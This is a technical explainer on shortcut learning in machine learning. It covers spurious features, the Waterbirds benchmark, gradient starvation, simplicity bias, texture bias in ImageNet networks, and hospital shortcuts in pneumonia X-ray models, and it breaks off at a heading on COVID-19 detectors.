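# Shortcut learning, underspecification and causal confusion in machine learning

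## What is shortcut learning?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers by relying on a feature that merely tends to accompany them. The model scores well on the usual test but makes mistakes when that feature no longer accompanies the right answer. For example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model can label them correctly by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Researchers have found image models that identify animals by the texture of their skin, and a pneumonia detector that relied on which hospital had taken the X-ray.

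Shortcut learning is discussed alongside two related problems, underspecification and causal confusion. Underspecification means that a training procedure can return many models that have equal test scores but behave differently elsewhere. Causal confusion occurs when a system that learns by imitating an expert relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but did not cause it. All three bear on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent under new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

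### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, for instance "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph. A feature is any property of the input that the classifier could use, such as the shape of a beak, the colour of the background or a signature in the corner. Nobody writes the decision rule by hand. The designers collect labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) until its answers match the labels. The ordinary recipe is empirical risk minimization, or ERM:

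$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training input, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of examples, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. ERM picks the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss on the training examples. The formula contains no term for how the model arrives at an answer. It also weights every example equally, so a rare kind of example has little effect on the average.

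The designers then test the model on examples that they held back at random. This is called an in-distribution test (many papers write "i.i.d. test") because the examples come from the same source as the training examples, in the same proportions. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data the model is later used on. A new camera or a new hospital can cause one. The in-distribution test contains no such shift by construction.

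### Four nested sets of rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a model might learn into four nested sets. Its toy task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

1. *All possible rules.* Most are useless. "Answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" is one of them, since both shapes contain white pixels.
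2. *Rules that fit the training data.* Some of these work only because they exploit accidents of the particular training pictures, and they fail on fresh ones.
3. *Rules that also pass the in-distribution test.* There are at least three: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, because the moons are smaller.
4. *The intended rule.* Here that is shape, which still works when the objects move or change size.

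Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on the task. It easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the class, so it had learned to use position. The training pictures contained no evidence that the designers wanted it to use shape. The shortcut also depended on the choice of model, since a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors all over the image, could not have taken it.

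Shape is the core feature, the property the designers intend the model to use. Position is a spurious feature because it predicts the answer in training but not reliably in the conditions that matter. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature, passes the in-distribution test and fails when the distribution shifts.

Shortcut learning is different from overfitting, though people sometimes confuse the two. An overfitted rule belongs to the second set but not the third, because it does well on the training examples and badly on the held-back ones. A shortcut does well on both, so comparing the two scores doesn't reveal it. A thousand extra pictures from the same source will expose an overfitted rule that depends on a few odd pixels, but if every star is in its usual corner, they will only confirm a shortcut based on corners.

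### Waterbirds, with numbers

The most widely used example with real photographs comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on repairing classifiers that learn shortcuts, gives the number of images for each combination of bird class and background.

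| Group | Training images | Rule that uses only the background | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | right | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | wrong | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | wrong | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | right | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | | 5,794 |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. The other 240 images make up the two minority groups, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong answer. The rule gets all of them wrong, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on whichever group it handles worst, is zero. Answering "landbird" every time would score 76.8%, so using the background alone raises accuracy by about 18 points.

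In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues instead split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, because a set with the training proportions would have contained too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. The background rule classifies 2,897 of the 5,794 test images correctly, exactly half.

A real network does better than the pure background rule, but by less than its average accuracy suggests. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, with ERM until it fitted the data. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. They weighted the average by the training proportions, so 97.3% estimates the accuracy on an ordinary in-distribution test. A designer who saw only that number would have had little reason to worry. The network must have made some use of the bird to reach 60.0% on the worst group. After a single pass through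 the training data, it was much closer to the pure background rule, with 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on the worst group.

A model can take a shortcut and overfit at the same time. The fully trained network classified every training image correctly, including those of waterbirds on land, but it misclassified many new images of that kind. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reproduced this pattern in a simplified linear version of the problem in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their model used the shortcut for the majority of examples and fitted the exceptions using noise specific to each one, which doesn't help it classify new exceptions. In Waterbirds, the overfitting affects groups that make up 5% of the training data, so it barely changes average accuracy.

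### From a horse to a name

Psychologists encountered shortcut learning long before computer scientists did. In the early 1900s, German audiences watched a horse named Hans answer arithmetic questions put by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. A commission of 13 experts looked for trickery and found none. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained in *Clever Hans* that the horse was responding to small movements that questioners made without realizing it. The exhibitions had tested Hans in-distribution, with a questioner who knew the answer. Pfungst introduced a distribution shift by also using questioners who did not know it. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, Hans was right 89% of the time when von Osten knew the answer and the horse could see him, and 6% of the time when von Osten did not know it.

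Geirhos and colleagues describe another animal case, citing a personal communication. Rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had appeared to be using fine differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

The best-known example in machine learning is a story with no documented source. The army trains an early neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network does perfectly on the photographs but fails in the field, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one. The web essay *Detecting Tanks* collects many contradictory versions of the story and quotes one printed in 1992 that already calls it a "legend". A likely origin is a guess by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in Los Angeles that a network built to detect tanks had merely learned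 to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

Later cases were better documented. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed that the standard image collections in computer vision differed so recognizably that a classifier could often identify which one a photograph came from. They called this problem dataset bias. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag in one photographer's horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labeled the picture "horse".

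By 2020, several fields were describing much the same problem under names such as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. That year, Geirhos and colleagues grouped these under the term "shortcut learning", which has remained in use.

### Intended by whom?

The weak point of their definition is the fourth set. Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Waterbirds. If the designers had wanted to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one.

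Steinmann and colleagues start their definition from a list of the features that are relevant to the task. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a model that relies on such a correlation takes a shortcut. The correlation may exist in the world, as with gulls and water, or only in the sample, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures. The definition is clear enough, but the difficulty lies in deciding which features belong on the list. It avoids a problem in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which requires a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect. If all the waterbirds in the data, and no other birds, were on water, the background would predict the label without error and would still be the wrong feature to use.

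Most researchers get by without a formal definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to see what their authors meant by "spurious". Some papers gave more than one reason for objecting to a correlation:

- 126 objected that it does not generalize
- 104 that it is irrelevant to the task
- 80 that it is harmful
- 53 that a human would not use it

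Only 12 papers used "spurious" in the causal sense it has in statistics. The most common definition, that a spurious correlation is one that fails to generalize, is less objective than it sounds because the papers rarely specify where the correlation has to generalize. Bell and Wang point out that no rule works under every conceivable distribution, so requiring correlations to generalize everywhere would make all of them spurious.

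Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, try to remove the designer's intention from the definition altogether. They split the input into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and impose two conditions on how these relate to the target $y$:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}$$

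The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". So in training the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, and in deployment it adds none. Shortcut learning is then reliance on $z_{\text{spurious}}$. Under this definition, the designers have to say where they will use the model, but no longer what they intended.

The definition, read strictly, excludes Waterbirds, even though networks trained with ERM use the background in that dataset. As Puli and colleagues observe, the bird's body determines the label. Once the bird is known, the background adds no information about the label, in training or anywhere else, so the first condition fails. The definition could cover Waterbirds if $z_{\text{core}}$ stood for whatever a network can make out of a small or half-hidden bird, since the background would then add information. But the core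 feature would then vary from one network to the next. This problem reflects a real distinction between spurious features that improve the best achievable training score and those that a model could ignore and still reach that score.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note that the field still has no agreed formal definition, and they define a shortcut as a relation between two features in a given model. For example, on pairs of pictures with the same kind of bird and different backgrounds, the background-only rule gives different answers although the labels agree. On pairs with the same background and different kinds of bird, it gives the same answer although the labels differ. Li and colleagues score each set of pairs by how often the model's answers agree minus how often the labels agree. The first set scores −1 and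 the second scores +1. Half the difference is the "shortcut bias", which here is 1, the maximum. A rule that uses only the bird has a shortcut bias of 0.

That measure is useful for testing a suspected shortcut feature, but it is too broad to serve as a definition. Li and colleagues prove that, relative to the core feature, some shortcut exists for any classifier that is right sometimes but not always. The classifier's own output can serve as the shortcut feature, so even a model that errs at random would count as taking a shortcut.

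*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on detecting faked speech, defines a shortcut as a causal path inside the system that runs from a nuisance, such as the recording conditions, through the input to the answer. It treats failure under shift as a symptom of the shortcut rather than its definition. A model could have such a path for years without failing if the conditions never changed. Detecting it requires changing the nuisance while holding the core feature fixed and seeing whether the answer changes. In Waterbirds, this intervention would be pasting the same gull onto a lake and then onto a forest.

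## Why does training by gradient descent prefer the easier feature?

A network could reach zero loss on Waterbirds by using only the bird, but ERM also allows many solutions that use the background. Which solution the network reaches depends partly on the training algorithm. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from random parameters and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. The network therefore learns earlier those features that lower the loss quickly, and learning them weakens the signal for learning others.

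### How an easy feature uses up the gradient

Take a problem with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The model gives each input a score $f(x)$, and the sign of the score is its answer. The margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The usual loss is the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy:

$$\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

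The second expression is the example's weight in the next training step. At the start, $m$ is about 0 and the weight is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised $m$ to 5, the weight is about 0.007. A harder feature in the same example then gets roughly one seventy-fifth of the gradient it would have had at the start, even if the network has learned nothing about it.

The name for this is gradient starvation. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined it for features that occur in many examples and slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a theorem about two features of unequal strength. If $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

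$$\frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2} < 0$$

Strengthening one feature reduces what the network learns about the other. The proof assumes that the two features are slightly coupled and that the network is in the "kernel regime", an idealization of very wide networks in which the parameters move so little that the output is a linear function of them.

Pezeshki and colleagues also give an example with points in a plane. When no straight line separated the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

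Starvation is weaker when the easy feature has exceptions, because relying on that feature lowers the margin on those examples and so raises their weight. Suppose a model uses only the shortcut, which is wrong for a share $\lambda$ of the training data. Its margin is $m$ on the majority and $-m$ on the minority, and $m$ stops growing when the two groups' gradients cancel, at $m = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. With a 10% minority, the margin stops at 2.2. The average weight is then $2\lambda(1-\lambda) = 0.18$, over a third of its starting value, and all of it would favour a core feature that is always right. With a 1% minority, the average weight is 0.02. Starvation therefore explains why a network learns the core feature late. It explains why a network may never learn to rely on that feature only if the exceptions are very rare or the network can fit them some other way.

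### Networks that used one feature out of fifty

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which every feature determines the label by itself, and the features differ only in how complicated a boundary they need. In a "linear" feature, negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and positive ones between 0.1 and 1, so one threshold separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. One dataset combined a single linear feature with 49 5-slab features.

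To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues randomized features in the test data, replacing each value with one drawn at random from the whole dataset to break the feature's link with the label. They measured the AUC, which is 1.0 if the network's scores rank the two classes perfectly and 0.5 if they rank them at random. Randomizing the linear feature lowered the AUC to 0.5, but randomizing all the 5-slab features at once left it at 1.0 and barely changed the scores.

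Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. Raising the number of complex features to 249 made no difference for the wide network Shah and colleagues tested. The networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them once the linear feature was gone.

The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, told the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

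This tendency to learn the simplest sufficient rule is called simplicity bias. It can lower a network's score even on an in-distribution test. In another experiment, the linear feature was right for only 95% of examples, while each of the more complex features was right for all of them. The networks still relied only on the linear feature and scored about 95%. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not help.

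Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a version of this result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. If exactly one feature separates the classes with a straight boundary, and the features are independent once the label is fixed, the network depends on that feature alone, however many other usable features there are. The theorem assumes that training converges and covers only the case where that feature classifies every example correctly.

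### Predictivity and availability

Real shortcuts do make mistakes, so a network often has to trade ease against reliability. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two. A feature's predictivity is the probability that it points to the right label. Its availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They generated data in three steps:

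1. Draw a label, then a core value and a shortcut value from bell curves centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. A larger $\mu$ makes a feature more predictive.
2. Multiply each value by an amplification factor $\alpha$ and lay it along its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions.
3. Add the two vectors to get the input.

Amplification makes a feature larger without adding any information about the label. An ideal classifier would take no notice of it.

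Even an ideal classifier may use the shortcut to some extent, since both features carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure shortcut bias relative to the best possible classifier:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance, measured over a grid of 900 test points, is how closely a model's answers follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core feature. It ranges from −1 for a model that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut.

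When the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 but was amplified 64 times, the networks relied on the shortcut more than they should have, and deeper networks were more biased toward it. In a separate comparison where both features were equally predictive, networks with nonlinear units were more biased than networks of the same size with linear units. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias.

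Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference in the kernel regime. Their linear network has no availability bias, while a network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $\alpha\mu$. Predictivities of 0.9 for the core feature and 0.85 for the shortcut correspond to $\mu = 1.28$ and $\mu = 1.04$, so by this formula amplifying the shortcut by a factor of about 1.24 cancels the core feature's advantage. The formula gives only the direction of the bias. It rests on several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, which is little guide to its size in practice.

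In images, enlarging a feature amplifies it. A ResNet-18, a common image network, was trained on images containing a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. It relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. On the Waterbirds dataset, enlarging the bird or removing colour from the background improved accuracy on images where the bird and background didn't match, even though the background remained equally predictive of the label.

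### A proof for a feature that the network has to build

Real networks build new features as they train, which the kernel regime leaves out. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer ReLU network that also builds features. It is trained on the logistic loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a batch of examples.

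Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Neither number carries any information about the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

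The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the scores are near zero and all examples have about the same weight. The third number correlates with the label directly, so the network's weights on it soon grow exponentially. Its weights on the XOR signal also grow, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so they fall far behind.

The second phase takes up most of training. Margins on the majority examples are now large, so those examples contribute less to the gradient and the spurious feature grows more slowly. Growth of the XOR signal slows even more, because its rate shrinks exponentially as the spurious feature gets stronger. According to the theorem, by the time a network trained without the spurious feature would have learned XOR, this network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as $d$ grows.

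This theorem requires $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so the minority share vanishes as $d$ grows. If the share stays fixed, the spurious feature reaches the balance point derived above and the signal may catch up. In simulations with 100 dimensions, the spurious feature still dominated at a 10% minority share. At larger shares, some neurons learned XOR later in training, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

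LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for a fixed minority share $\lambda$, but in a simplified model with one neuron they find that the signal grows at a rate of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. The rate is 0.40 for a 10% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so the signal grows more slowly when exceptions are rarer.

### Data, loss, architecture or optimizer?

In the simplest model of a shortcut, the core value equals $y$, and the spurious value is +1 or −1 and usually equals $y$. Given enough time, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. That classifier puts no weight on the spurious value, however few training examples have a spurious value that differs from $y$. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes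 of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, set out to explain why models still rely on shortcuts in real training.

Part of Nagarajan and colleagues' answer is that gradient descent is slow to discard the spurious feature, whose relative influence fades only like $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Halving that influence means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. To isolate this effect, they started with images in which the spurious feature was uninformative and copied one group until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Exact copies don't change the max-margin classifier, yet the networks relied more on the spurious feature.

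Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the rest of the preference to the geometry of real data. They observed on standard image collections that a linear classifier needs larger weights to fit more images. It can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature to fit the majority and the core features just well enough to fit the few exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the data. The max-margin classifier then gives the spurious feature a weight of at least $1-2\sqrt{r}$. If $r$ is 0.04, this weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the spurious feature lowers a margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. They also prove that linear models do not rely on the spurious feature in tasks with neither the time problem nor the geometric one.

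Puli and colleagues instead blame the loss, because it favours the max-margin solution. In their linear example, the core feature again equals $y$, but the shortcut is ten times as large and is right 90% of the time. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut therefore gives the same margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature. They trained a model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each, most of them noise. It fitted every training example but scored below 40% when they reversed the correlation. The model had fewer parameters than examples, so an excess of parameters cannot explain the failure. They prove that a model with equal margins on all of these examples would use only the core feature, and they propose losses that rise again once a margin gets too large.

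Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reply that controlling the margin is not always enough. They split a network's output into components that it learns at different speeds. The fast components correspond to large clusters of similar examples, which in a biased dataset are the ones that share the shortcut. These components also keep more influence after training. In their linear model with squared-error loss, separate clusters at right angles, each with a centre at distance 1 from the origin, get weights of

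$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the spread within clusters. If $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With no spread, both get 1. So uneven data can favour a shortcut under a different loss, provided that examples vary within each cluster.

Linear networks were nearly unbiased in Hermann and colleagues' experiments but badly biased in Puli and colleagues', and the loss accounts for much of the difference. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error, and the best linear fit under squared error makes the same predictions however the features are rescaled. The max-margin classifier does change with scale. Availability can therefore matter because of either nonlinear units or the logistic loss.

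Evidence about the optimizer's role is weaker. Li and colleagues argue that gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the core feature. In their experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias, and adding noise to the images increased it. But their theory assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for the two features, so it doesn't cover the early competition between them. Small batches also don't always help, since tuning the batch size did not help in the experiment with the 95% feature.

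### Is this preference also why networks generalize?

Large networks can fit even random labels, so their ability to fit the training data does not explain why they do well on new examples. A common explanation is that gradient descent finds simple rules first. On this view, simplicity bias is why deep learning works, and removing it would do more harm than good.

Pezeshki and colleagues largely accept the premise. If the strongest features are as reliable in use as in training, gradient starvation keeps the network from fitting weaker features that might be accidents of the sample. But gradient descent includes no test of whether the data meet this condition. The results on the 95% feature also show that a preference for simpler features can reduce accuracy even without distribution shift, although that dataset was artificial.

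It may be possible to keep the benefit of learning easy features and reduce the harm. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can fit the book by learning the arrows, and training then does little to teach it chess. They think the network can learn the arrows without harm as long as it also learns chess. Their remedy penalizes large scores, so that examples continue to influence training after the network has fit them using the easy feature.

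They tested the penalty on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This is evidence that the trade-off can be favourable, but weaker evidence that it is easy to obtain, because they used a modified penalty with four settings to tune.

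## Which shortcuts do image classifiers and medical models take?

Researchers planted most of the shortcuts described so far. Networks trained on ordinary photographs and hospital X-rays also learn shortcuts that nobody planted, and in those cases it is harder to tell which feature a network is using.

### Texture or shape?

Many image networks learn from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the view, common in the 2010s, that such networks recognize objects by their shape, as people do. They showed convolutional networks (CNNs) pictures in which shape and texture conflict. To make these, they started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 categories. They then used an algorithm that repaints one picture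 in the surface patterns of another to combine them into 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant.

People saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on a category. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81% of the time. The architecture could therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet put little pressure on it to do so. Even a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10.0% of the repainted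 ones.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the cue-conflict design:

- The repainting carries over colour and bits of outline along with texture, so a "texture" answer may be a response to those.
- It covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture cue more of the picture than the shape cue.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have nudged them toward shape.

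Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and suppressed shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

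| | Texture smoothed | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| Humans | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older network relies mainly on local shape. But by their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Because the two alterations differ in strength, the gap between 79.5% and 27.6% is a poor guide to which feature matters more. It is safer to compare networks and people under the same alteration, and there the older ResNet-50 still looks unusually dependent on texture. Smoothing reduced its accuracy by a fifth and people's by 2%.

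Part of the original claim still holds, because older ImageNet networks depend much more than people do on small-scale detail, which includes both texture and fragments of outline. The size of the texture bias is less certain, since Geirhos and colleagues themselves found a weaker one when they simply filled silhouettes with texture. Convolutional networks are not texture-biased by nature, and Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to the training data. The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture, but better training closed most of the gap to human performance on shuffled pictures and over a third of it on smoothed ones.

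Texture is not always a shortcut. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images relied on it more than networks for ordinary photographs did. Fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, so texture may well be the core feature for recognizing them.

### Animals in the wrong place

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. Its top label for a cow in a pasture was "cow", but "cow" was not among its top five labels for a cow on a beach.

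"Recognition in Terra Incognita" tested how well a classifier recognizes animals at new locations, using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. The classifier was trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19.06% on pictures from other days at the same locations and 41.04% at nine new locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The gap fell from about 22 to 11 percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings mattered, but the error rate still more than doubled at new locations. The experiment cannot isolate the background's effect, because lighting, viewing angle and camera type also change from place to place, and a crop keeps some of the background.

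Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, came closer to isolating the effect of backgrounds. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% when the new background came from the same class as the object, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Only the 6-point gap between the last two scores measures the effect of a background that no longer indicates the class. The 20-point gap between the first and last scores also reflects rough edges and other pasting flaws, which both sets of altered pictures share.

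That effect ranged from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained directly on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and using more pictures hardly changed it.

They also trained networks on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed. These networks reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. In a worst-case test, they searched for backgrounds that would mislead a network and found at least one for 87.5% of the objects. A random background misleads a network much less often.

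Some use of the background is reasonable. People also rely on context when an object is blurred or half hidden, and a classifier that ignored it would do worse on ordinary photographs. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds, the background had almost no effect on its predictions, but it was less accurate on the original pictures.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

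Medical models often use the hospital as a shortcut, much as image classifiers use the background. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network.

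A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score 0.861 on the first test. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Networks trained on only one system did about as well on that system's X-rays, with AUCs of 0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for NIH. Pooling the data therefore improved the score mainly by adding comparisons between patients from different systems, which the network could get right by recognizing the hospital.

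Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Technicians place metal markers on the patient to indicate left and right, and these differ between hospitals, but the network could identify the source from most regions of the image without them. Its success doesn't establish that a pneumonia detector uses the hospital system to make its predictions, because a network may carry information that doesn't influence its answer.

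To test whether a model used the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospital systems. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but changed how the cases were divided between the systems, which varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
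|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on the in-distribution test. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to make its predictions, because the hospital was equally easy to decode in all five sets. The decline in Indiana is less certain, since Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays and the margins of error are wide.

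Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates differed, at 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients.

### COVID-19 detectors and X-rays without lungs

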